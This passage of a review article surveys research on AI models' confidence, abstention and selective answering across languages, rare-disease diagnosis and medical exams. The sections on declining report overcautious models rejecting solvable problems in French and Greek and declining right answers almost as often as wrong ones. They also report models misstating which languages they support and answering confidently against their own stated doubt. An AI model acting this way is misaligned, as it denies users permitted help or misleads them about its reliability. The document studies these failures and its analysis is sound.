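Tamil speakers got fewer automatic answers (80% coverage, against 85% in English), and the error rate among those answers was twice as high.

The loss also depended heavily on the base model. Decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. The two groups differed little in German, Spanish and Malay. A company that compared products only in English, or even in several European languages, would not learn that one of them was much worse for its Tamil users.

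### One threshold in 51 languages

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested three commercial decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 short requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. For each request, the models chose one of 59 intents, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The system would handle a request automatically if the top intent had a probability of at least 0.9, and would otherwise pass the request to a person.

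OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese. It gave that answer a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply.

To measure this effect, the researchers looked only at requests that a model got right in both English and the other language. If B_L is the set of such requests for language L, and H is 1 when the system handles a request and 0 when it doesn't, the paired gap is

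$$d_L = \frac{1}{|B_L|}\sum_{u \in B_L}\bigl(H_{\text{en}}(u) - H_L(u)\bigr)$$

For example, if a model gets 500 requests right in both English and Swahili, and the system handles 400 of them in English but only 300 in Swahili, the gap is 20 percentage points. Yao and colleagues averaged this gap over the 50 languages other than English.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paired gap | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
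| Coverage, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Highest selective error in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| ECE, English | 4.0 points | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| ECE, range over all languages | 2.2–5.7 | 2.4–8.8 | 3.5–9.4 |

The paired gap favoured English over every other language on all three models. With gpt-6-luna, it ranged from 2 points for Japanese to 37 for Javanese. The system rarely made errors on the requests it handled, so the threshold limited errors but gave speakers of other languages less automatic service than English speakers.

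For gpt-6-luna, coverage was detectably lower than in English in 45 languages, but ECE wasn't detectably different in any. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 95% confidence on 60% of English requests and 27% of Javanese requests, and 50% confidence on the rest. Its accuracy is then 77% in English and 62% in Javanese, close to the real figures of 78% and 64%. ECE is zero in both languages, yet a 0.9 threshold withholds 26% of the right answers in English and 59% in Javanese.

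Lower accuracy explains only part of English's lead in coverage. A cautious model could reasonably be less confident in Javanese, since more of its Javanese answers are wrong and nobody knows in advance which ones. But when Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage as if every model got 75% of requests right in every language, English still led by an average of 6.9 to 9.0 points. English also stayed ahead when each language had its own threshold for the same error rate, although translating requests into English first nearly closed the gap at 0.9.

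Confidence also depended on wording that had little to do with the answer. In the main study, the instructions and descriptions of the options were in English. In a smaller test with 150 requests per language, the researchers translated both into the user's language. The average gap for gpt-6-luna grew from 8.3 points to 18.1. Its coverage in Japanese fell from 56% to 27%, although its accuracy stayed at 84% and it made no errors on the requests it handled with either set of instructions. The other two models showed no detectable change. A developer who translated the instructions to help Japanese users could halve the share of their requests that the model handles, with no gain in accuracy.

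### Requests that began in another language

Nearly all of these tests translate English text, which might favour English, and the models may have seen the original questions in training. To check, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. The systems still handled the English version more often. Among requests that a model got right in both versions, the gap was 28.5 points for OpenAI's model, 33.4 for Microsoft's and 25.0 for Perplexity's.

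These gaps are much larger than the main study's averages of 8.6 to 11.7 points, but those averages include well-resourced languages such as German and Japanese. The main study's gaps for Swahili and Amharic were between 17 and 30 points, so the choice of languages may account for most of the increase. The check still shows that English has an advantage even when the English text is the translation.

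Testing models on machine-translated questions can also hide errors. Du and colleagues compared human translations of the same questions with translations by a language model. The decision models scored higher on the machine-translated version in all 23 comparisons. On Belebele in Tamil, accuracy fell 15.3 points from English with human translations but 6.2 points with machine translations. A company that used a language model to translate its English test questions could wrongly conclude that its product works well in Tamil.

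### Withheld answers and confident errors

The threshold was much less protective on a harder task. Yao and colleagues also gave gpt-6-luna 300 XNLI sentence pairs in each of 15 languages. The task, the same as in MultiNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates for gpt-6-luna at a threshold of 0.9.

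| Task and language | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective error | Wrong answers given, per 100 questions | Right answers withheld, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, English | 78% | 59% | 5% | 3 | 22 |
| Intent, Swahili | 66% | 36% | 6% | 2 | 32 |
| Intent, Javanese | 64% | 27% | 8% | 2 | 39 |
| Inference, English | 82% | 68% | 11% | 7 | 21 |
| Inference, Swahili | 65% | 56% | 28% | 16 | 25 |
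| Inference, Urdu | 64% | 47% | 29% | 14 | 31 |

The model's accuracy in Swahili was nearly the same on both tasks, but the results for users were very different. On the intent task, the threshold stopped nearly all the errors. Swahili speakers received slightly fewer wrong answers per 100 requests than English speakers, but more of their requests went unanswered. On the inference task, they received more than twice as many wrong answers as English speakers and also had more right answers withheld.

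The 28% error rate is also far higher than the confidence scores implied. Every answer that passed had a confidence of at least 90%, so at most 10% should have been wrong. Even in English, the error rate was slightly above 10%.

The inference results come from one model and a fairly small sample, and translation may have contributed to the errors. If a translator slightly changed a sentence's meaning, the recorded answer might no longer be right. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on XNLI averaged 91.2% in English, 87.1% with machine translations and 81.2% with human ones, so the choice of translation affects measured accuracy.

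The 25 models in Du and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern across tasks. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points on XNLI but hardly at all when the models only had to identify a text's topic. Du and colleagues suggest that a model can still recognise what a translated text is about, but is less able to judge what it implies or whether it is toxic. On safety tasks in Swahili, the models' confidence fell by 11.6 points less than their accuracy. A moderation filter with a confidence threshold chosen in English could therefore make many confident mistakes about Swahili posts.

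Lower coverage in a language doesn't show that a system is being careful enough there. On the inference questions, gpt-6-luna's coverage fell from 68% in English to 56% in Swahili, but the error rate among the answers it gave rose from 11% to 28%.

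## Does confidence track error on rare diseases?

Reference databases estimate how many people have each disease, so researchers can classify medical questions by rarity directly. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,000 records of real patients from Phenopacket Store, a public collection that draws many of its records from published case reports. Each record lists a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed diagnosis. The models received only the findings and had to rank five possible diseases, with a confidence for each. The study counts a disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, and 939 of the patients had such a disease.

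Eight of the models were small open ones that a hospital could run on its own computers. Seven of them put the right disease first in 33 to 41% of the less rare cases, and the eighth did so in 7%. On ultra-rare diseases, none of the eight got more than 4.6% right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from 2026, reached 22.4% with its reasoning mode on. That figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because the model returned no usable answer for 90 of the ultra-rare patients, who tended to be the harder cases.

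A few well-known diseases exaggerate the drop. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for about a third of the less rare cases in the collection. If every disease counts equally, the small models average about 10% on less rare diseases and between 1.3% and 4.9% on ultra-rare ones.

Prevalence is also an imperfect measure of training data, since doctors may write a lot about a disease that few people have. The gap remained when Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with similar numbers of cases in the collection, but they could match only 13 pairs. They also cite another benchmark, RareArena, in which accuracy was higher for diseases that medical papers mentioned more often, but was not lower for rarer diseases. So it is unclear how much of the drop comes from thin data.

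### Too few right answers to choose from

A hospital that doesn't need a diagnosis for every patient could use the system's first suggestion only for the 10% of patients with the highest confidence scores, and require at least half of those suggestions to be right. On ultra-rare diseases, none of the small models could meet this target, even with perfect confidence scores.

Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the eight models, at 4.6%, or 46 correct answers for every 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases. At 10% coverage, the system endorses 100 of the 1,000 suggestions. Even if perfect confidence scores placed all 46 correct answers among those 100, the other 54 would be wrong, so selective accuracy could not exceed 46%.

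The same counting works for any model. If p is the share of all cases that the model gets right and c is the coverage, then N cases contain pN right answers, and the system gives cN answers. The number of right answers it gives can't exceed pN or cN. Dividing by cN gives

$$\text{selective accuracy} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

Neither recalibration nor a better measure of uncertainty can raise this ceiling, because they change the confidence attached to each answer but not the answer itself. The hospital would need a more accurate model, lower coverage, a lower target or a looser definition of success. Even if it counted an answer as correct whenever the right disease appeared in the top five, the ceiling would still rule out four of the eight small models.

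| Model | Right on less rare diseases | Right on ultra-rare diseases | Highest possible accuracy on ultra-rare diseases at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 46% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% |

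The ceiling doesn't constrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro here. With reasoning, it would get 224 of 1,000 patients right, more than twice the 100 that the system endorses. With a 50% target, the ceiling would matter only if the hospital wanted coverage above about 45%.

Only about 11% of Llama-3.1-8B's most confident answers (the top 2 to 3%) were correct, even though the model had enough correct answers overall to fill that group.

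### Stated confidence on ultra-rare diseases

The small models differed greatly in how well their stated confidence separated their correct answers from their wrong ones. On ultra-rare diseases, the AUROC was 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, barely better than chance, and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which looks excellent.

But the 32-billion-parameter model's confidence was far too high. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones, which suggests that its stated confidence averaged at least 70% on questions it nearly always got wrong.

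The model's good AUROC didn't produce a usable threshold either. It gave 140 patients with ultra-rare diseases the same top confidence score, so no threshold could select only the most confident 10% (about 90 patients). About 16% of those 140 diagnoses were right, which is nearly four times the model's average and accounts for more than half of all its right answers. But a clinician who trusted the model only when it was most confident would still have accepted a wrong diagnosis about five times in six.

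Token probabilities did worse. For the same model, their AUROC fell from 0.79 on less rare diseases to 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, where a confidence threshold would have favoured wrong answers over correct ones.

DeepSeek's stated confidence was much more useful. The most confident 10% of its ultra-rare diagnoses were right roughly 69 to 79% of the time (calculated from the published differences), compared with 16 to 22% of all its ultra-rare diagnoses. But these figures come from breaking ties in the model's favour. With ties broken at random, only one of the three versions tested still met the 50% target.

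The result also depended on detailed patient records. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the most distinctive 30% of each patient's findings, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. Among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence scores, only 21.5% were correct. That figure could have been about 56% if the scores had ranked every correct answer above the wrong ones, so they were now a poor guide to which answers were correct.

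### The lead over the runner-up

Doctors already have other software for this task, which compares a patient's findings with a curated profile of each disease. Jiang and colleagues built a simple version, called a retriever, that adds up the findings the patient and the profile share, giving more weight to unusual ones. It put the right disease first in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases, much more often than the small language models and slightly more often than DeepSeek, although the difference from DeepSeek could be due to chance.

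The score such a tool gives the leading disease is a poor signal of confidence because it mostly reflects how many findings the doctor recorded. Suppose one patient has 20 recorded findings and the two leading diseases score 90 and 88. Another has six, and the leading diseases score 40 and 25. The top score is higher for the first patient, even though the tool barely separates that patient's two candidates and clearly favors one for the second patient.

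The top-two margin is the leader's score minus the runner-up's, which is 2 for the first patient and 15 for the second. To see why it helps, write the score of disease d for patient x as

$$s(d \mid x) = b(x) + r(d \mid x)$$

where b(x) is an amount that all candidates share for that patient and r is what distinguishes them. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels b(x) and leaves only the difference between the candidates.

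Among patients with ultra-rare diseases, the retriever's diagnosis was right 45.8% of the time for the 10% with the highest top scores and 81.0% of the time for the 10% with the largest margins. The researchers also tried a combined system, which used a small language model's diagnosis if it was among the retriever's top five and otherwise used the retriever's own. When this system answered only for the 10% of patients with the largest margins, its accuracy was 74 to 81%, depending on the language model.

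Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use, showed the same pattern with lower accuracy. It ranks genes instead of diseases, and it put the right gene first for 13.3% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Among the 10% with the largest margins, it did so for 29.0%, with an uncertainty range of about 18 to 43%. Selecting answers by top score didn't work because 228 patients tied at the cutoff. Between 0% and 4.3% of the selected answers were right, depending on how the ties were broken. This was not a test of Exomiser as clinics usually run it, because it normally also uses the patient's genetic variants, which could break such ties.

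A large margin can still be misleading if the right answer isn't among the candidates. The retriever's list always included the patient's disease, but a real patient might have one that nobody has catalogued. To test this, Jiang and colleagues removed some of the abstracts from SciFact, a task that matches scientific claims to research abstracts. The margin was better than the top score at predicting whether the top-ranked abstract was relevant (AUROC of about 0.83 against 0.75 to 0.79), but worse at predicting whether any relevant abstract remained (0.65 to 0.70 against 0.70 to 0.72). When every candidate fits badly, all the scores are low, but the margin doesn't reflect this because it measures only the difference between scores.

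A developer needs cases with known diagnoses to tell whether the top score or the margin is the better signal, because the scores alone can't show it. Suppose the two signals vary independently and half of the answers are right. In one hospital, the right answers might be the half with the largest margins, while in another they might be the half with the highest top scores. The scores could be identical in both hospitals, but at 50% coverage, the answers selected by the better signal would all be right, and only half of those selected by the other would be.

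### Patients with few recorded findings

The margin removes the amount that all candidates share, but the gap between the leading candidates also tends to grow as doctors record more findings. Diagnoses for patients with short records are therefore much less likely to be marked reliable. Of the 2,000 patients in the sample, 217 had only one or two recorded findings, and the system marked none of their diagnoses as reliable, compared with 24.6% of diagnoses for patients with more than 15 findings.

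The retriever was only a little less accurate for the patients it never marked. It put the right disease first for 19.4% of them, compared with 24.0% of patients with eight to eleven findings. About 42 of these 217 unmarked patients therefore had a correct first suggestion that could never be marked. Like the Javanese speakers whose correct requests fell below a threshold, they missed out on support rather than receiving a confident wrong answer.

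Jiang and colleagues point out that these are likely to be patients at their first appointment, those seeing general practitioners, and those in health systems that don't routinely code findings in detail. Correcting the scores for the amount of information recorded would reduce accuracy in the top 10% from 81.0% to 70.7%. A hospital would have to decide whether fairer access justifies the additional confident errors.

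In the proposed design, a patient without the mark still gets the full list of possible diseases. This withholds less information than refusing to answer, but clinicians may treat a missing mark as evidence against the diagnosis.

When a patient's record is short, a low confidence score could also prompt a system to ask for more information instead of withholding a diagnosis. In *RareLens* (2026), GPT-5 put the right disease first in 57.1% of 8,567 rare-disease cases using information from the first visit, and in 81.0% after follow-up information arrived. The system described in *HPOQuest* (2026) chooses further questions about a patient's findings, and it helped most when the initial record was sparse.

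### Shared sources and confident mistakes

The retriever's results may be greatly inflated. Curators often use the same publication to write a patient's record and to add findings to the profile of that patient's disease, so the retriever is partly matching the patient with a description of the same patient. One curator account created 98.7% of the records in the collection, and the same curator contributed about 21,800 entries to the disease profiles.

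Without any correction, the retriever got 49.4% of ultra-rare cases right. Removing profile findings supported only by the patient's own publication reduced accuracy to 25.6%. Removing every finding that publication supports, even if other publications support it too, reduced accuracy to 5.2%. The first correction probably leaves some overlap, while the second discards valid evidence, so Jiang and colleagues treat 5.2% to 25.6% as the plausible range.

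Under the strict check, the 10% of answers with the largest margins had a right diagnosis only 12.3% of the time, instead of about 80%. These answers were still better than average, but too rarely right to be called reliable. With overall accuracy at 5.2%, the ceiling for that top 10% is 52%, so this is another case in which a 50% target was possible but the system fell far short of it.

The same group measured the overlap in a second tool, Phenomizer, in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Phenomizer's accuracy fell from 44.8% to 12.2% when they removed evidence found only in the patient's own publication. In a subset of 597 cases, removing this evidence reduced accuracy by 23 points, but removing the same number of comparable findings from other publications made almost no difference. The loss therefore came from the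 shared source and not just from shorter profiles.

The retriever's results on data from elsewhere are more encouraging. It got 23.0% right on 243 ultra-rare patients from three collections with other curators, near the top of the range. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 53.8% across the three collections, so its performance at a new hospital is hard to predict. The language models may also have had an unfair advantage, since their training data could include the original case reports.

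Even on the favourable figures, 58 of the 200 diagnoses marked as confident were wrong when the researchers applied one threshold to patients of all prevalence groups. For 41 of these, the suggested disease had no measurable relation to the real one. Another 15 would have led to a suitable genetic test. In seven of those 15, however, the suggested condition was dominant and the real one recessive, or the reverse. In one case the system confused two forms of Robinow syndrome, a disorder of bone growth. The test might still find the cause, but a family that relied on the suggestion would get the wrong estimate of the risk to future children.

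To certify that a confidence threshold gives 80% accuracy at 10% coverage, a hospital would need about 2,660 marked cases, which means about 26,600 ultra-rare patients. The whole collection contains only 4,780. The hospital would need this many because the measured accuracy, 81%, is barely above the target. Certifying 70% would take only about 50 marked cases.

Those estimates assume that the cases are independent, but errors tend to be the same for patients with the same disease. The 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases in the sample therefore provide only as much information as about 270 to 320 independent ones. Hospitals will also regularly see patients whose diseases are absent from the data used to set the threshold. When the test patients had such diseases, the error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 11 to 44% of trials.

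### Newer models and other tests of medical confidence

Most rare-disease results for stronger models concern accuracy rather than confidence. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 873 cases from Phenopacket Store. The model put the right disease first in 22.9% of cases on its own, and in 59.6% with search tools and a diagnostic procedure written with clinicians. For diseases that the researchers couldn't link to Orphanet, a rare-disease database, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 60.7%. These diseases are often recently described or poorly indexed, so training data on them is probably thin. Claude Opus 4.6 reached similar accuracy with the same procedure.

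If these gains hold up, the ceiling will rarely matter for such systems. But the tools search medical papers and databases built from them, so shared sources may have helped here too. The improvement was much smaller for 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people still undiagnosed after ordinary medical investigation. GPT-5.3 got 16.7% right alone and 20.4% with an adapted procedure. These patients are also harder to diagnose, which could explain the smaller improvement just as well.

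Another test on patients from the same network shows that accuracy can be inflated when a patient's notes already mention the diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) gave referral letters for 72 patients to CaBot, a diagnostic system running on GPT-5.4. CaBot's first choice was right for 48.6% of all the patients, but for only six (23.1%) in a subset of 26 whose letters didn't mention the diagnosis.

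On less specialised cases, the newest models do far better. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.7% on diagnosis and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%. A patient with an ultra-rare disease can't judge from those figures how much to trust either model's confidence, because the small models in the prevalence study also did much better on more common diseases.

Studies that measure models' confidence in medicine mostly use cases other than rare diseases. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of models that read medical images as well as text, found that several gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best match between confidence and the quality of their diagnoses, while several open and specialist medical models had negative scores on that measure.

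Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to distinguish Alzheimer-type decline from cognitive problems caused by depression. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88, but that figure rests on seven errors in 108 trials. Five of the seven came from the nine trials in which moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression. On those nine, the model was right 44.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 72.8%. They covered only three invented patients, each presented in three ways, so the result suggests that a good overall score can hide overconfidence on some kinds of cases, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

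In a larger study, *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, with 82.8% accuracy and an average confidence of 80.9%. The researchers then replaced each right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

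The replacement option is a little unfair, because a question can contain enough information even if the list lacks the right answer, and then no option is accurate. A model could still report low confidence, but GPT-5's average confidence fell only to 69.1%, and the share of questions it got wrong with confidence above 80% rose from 3.4% to 18.6%.

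## Do models decline more often where they are more often wrong?

Most chatbots show no confidence score, so the only protection users see is the chatbot declining to answer. In Dahl and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 declined most often when asked for district court citations, but nearly all the district court citations it did give were false. A high abstention rate on topics where a model is often wrong is therefore little evidence that its remaining answers are reliable.

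Suppose two chatbots would each get 35 of 100 rare questions right if they had to answer them all, and each declines 40 when allowed to. The first declines 14 questions it would have got right and 26 it would have got wrong, or 40% of each group. Its other 60 answers are still 35% right, the same accuracy expected from declining questions at random. The second declines 3 questions it would have got right (9%) and 37 it would have got wrong (57%), so 32 of its 60 answers are right, or 53%.

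To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask every question twice, once requiring an answer and once allowing the model to decline. The researcher can then compare how often the model declines questions it got right when forced to answer with how often it declines those it got wrong. This comparison has to be made separately for each region, because a model might decline more often on questions it would get wrong about New York law but not about Wyoming law. Most published studies report only part of this comparison.

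### Declining by language

In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) looked for refusals in 203 languages, more than any other study described here. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write stories, hold practice conversations, translate and write code, and report that they explicitly permitted the models to refuse. The models still typically attempted the tasks more than 94% of the time, and often more than 98%.

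The models' results were much worse than their willingness to answer suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code for 86% of the programming tasks and Qwen 3.5 for 59%, so even if every refusal had prevented a faulty program, most faulty programs would have remained. The published coding prompt doesn't mention refusing, but the story and translation prompts do. GPT-5.4, the best translator of the five models, scored only 35 out of 100 for overlap with reference translations from English. That measure also marks down good translations that use different words, so it doesn't show how many were bad enough to withhold. The paper doesn't break refusals down by language, so it is unclear whether the few refusals were in the languages with the most errors.

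Asking a model which languages it supports does not give a reliable answer. Mukherjee and colleagues asked in 20 different ways, and Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 to 183 languages. GPT-5.4 listed 187 across the 20 versions. The researchers then had it write a sentence in each language and checked the results with language-identification software. This left 134 languages, only 25 of which remained in all 20 versions.

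The models also denied knowing languages they could partly handle. Claude Opus 4.6 said it couldn't write or speak Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, and then translated an Acehnese sentence into English. The paper calls this a contradiction, but a model may be able to translate from a language without writing it well. GPT-5.4's denial that it knew Tagalog is even weaker evidence, because the question had called the language "Q34057".

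Refusal rates and error rates must come from the same models to be comparable, because the accuracy gap between languages varies widely by model. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on questions that medical experts had checked in nine languages. On multiple-choice and sentence-comparison tasks, average accuracy was 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Open and specialist medical models account for most of that drop. For the five proprietary models, the gap between the six higher-resource languages and the three lower-resource ones (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) was 1.9 to 5.5 points.

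The researchers counted refusals for four proprietary models, on open-ended questions. No model refused more than 2% of questions in any language:

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | All nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.5% | 2% | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had no obvious reason to refuse more in the lower-resource languages. GPT-5.4's answers scored 4.31 out of 5 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the others, and Gemini 3 Flash's scored 3.93 in both. GPT-4o did refuse more in Swahili and Zulu, but that amounts to 6 and 8 refusals out of 400, and the study didn't measure its accuracy. Comparing these rates with the 28.9-point drop therefore doesn't show that the models failed to react. *HealMed* also cautions that refusals may reflect a company's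 policies, so some may be safety refusals. There are no refusal figures for the open models, where abstention could have helped most.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, and counted separately how often they rejected unsolvable problems and how often they wrongly rejected solvable ones. When the prompt warned that some problems had no solution, Gemma 4 and two Qwen3 models rejected about the same share of unsolvable problems in all three languages, but they rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. Greek speakers therefore lost more answers without being better protected from impossible problems. Some of those lost answers might have been wrong, though, because the models can't solve every solvable problem.

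### Declining by subject

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models admit when they don't know a fact. It put 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including law and health, to 36 models. The models had no search tools and were instructed that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would score zero. Only three models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025.

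The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by all the questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. A model can lower this rate by declining at random, so a lower rate doesn't show that the model can tell which of its answers would be wrong. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right. If it answers them all, its hallucination rate is 40/40, or 100%. If it declines half of them at random, it gives 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The rate falls to 20/70, or 29%, although 60% of its answers are right in both cases.

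The next table combines the launch results with the latest ones from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped the questions that had become too easy. Several entries are calculated from the published rates. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
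| GPT-5, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but the answers it gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's, so a user who received an answer was no safer with Haiku. Haiku probably didn't decline at random. If it had, it could have got about 42% of all the questions right by answering every one, which is unlikely for a small model on questions this hard. The benchmark can't show how selective Haiku was, because Haiku never had to answer the questions it declined.

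Gemini 4 Carbon gives much stronger evidence of selective abstention. If it had declined at random, it would have known about 93% of all the answers, but the highest accuracy recorded for any model is 68%. If it would have got 70% right when forced to answer, it declined about 16% of the questions it would have got right and 85% of those it would have got wrong. A current model can therefore decline more often on the difficult facts it would get wrong, at least on average.

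The published results don't show whether models decline more often in the subjects where they are more often wrong. Artificial Analysis reports only net scores for each field, in a chart coloured to show the best and worst models, so a low score in law could mean many wrong answers or hardly any answers. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources come from the US and the UK.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports how often models failed to decline in each subject. The researchers gave models a shared pool of answer options for several questions and removed some of the right answers, so the correct response to those questions was to decline. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model tested, picked an answer for 17% of the questions it should have declined on QuALITY, a reading test, 38% on GPQA, a graduate science exam, and 54% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of specialist medical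 questions with images. The Qwen models picked an answer for 90 to 100% of such questions in every subject.

Every one of those answers was wrong, so the figures measure only how often models withheld would-be errors in each subject. Gemini withheld 83% of them in the reading test but only 46% in specialist medicine. This makes sense, because it is easiest to notice that the right answer is missing when you know what it is. However, a patient would need the higher rate in specialist medicine.

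Older models varied even more. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and o1, on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. The models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in a set about things nobody knows, but almost none in a medical set with missing patient details. Making a model larger barely helped, and training it to reason step by step reduced correct abstention by 24% on average.

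More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They abstained better on maths problems with missing information but worse on questions about events after their training ended. Like other tests with unanswerable questions, this test provides little evidence about gaps in a model's own memory, but its results suggest that a model's willingness to decline in one subject poorly predicts its willingness in another.

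### Answering against the model's own confidence

A model may report doubt and answer anyway. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. By the same break-even reasoning as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring proposal, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1+λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. But the models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence was right to stay nearly the same, because a penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right, but they should have declined more often as the penalty rose.

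On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 points or more. At a penalty of 10, an answer with a 67% chance of being right loses 2.6 points on average. The model's decisions about whether to answer matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence in these decisions made almost no difference.

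Wang and colleagues then applied the formula outside the model, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. All ten scores improved but stayed below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The models were too confident for the rule to work properly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched its confidence 62% of the time, but largely because it was so often overconfident. A product would need both better confidence scores and a reliable way to act on them.

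By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o was more likely to decline when it was less confident. Models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth for declining. A 10-point increase in GPT-4o's first-round confidence, measured by its token probabilities, lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models analysed.

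To test for cause and effect, the researchers added a pattern to Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that distinguished confident answers from unconfident ones. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when pushed towards low confidence and only 7% when pushed towards high confidence, so its internal confidence did affect whether it declined.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues allowed models to abstain but also told them to "provide your best answer". Kumaran and colleagues listed declining as a numbered option and told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Even with this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

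A model can also use its confidence to decide when to answer without using it well. Gemma answered 93% of the questions when pushed towards high confidence and 33.5% when pushed towards low confidence, but the accuracy of its answers rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%, because the extra caution was almost as likely to remove a right answer as a wrong one.

### Naming the option to abstain

How often a model declines can depend far more on how the prompt offers abstention than on the level of certainty it demands. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'"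 raised this to 91%.

With that line in place, the models' abstention rate fell by 0.8 points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made them more cautious. Without the line, the rate fell by 5.5 points, and some models answered questions at a higher threshold that they had declined at a low one. The jump in abstention from 20% to 91% was only a response to the wording, but a developer who saw it might think the models had learned to follow the threshold.

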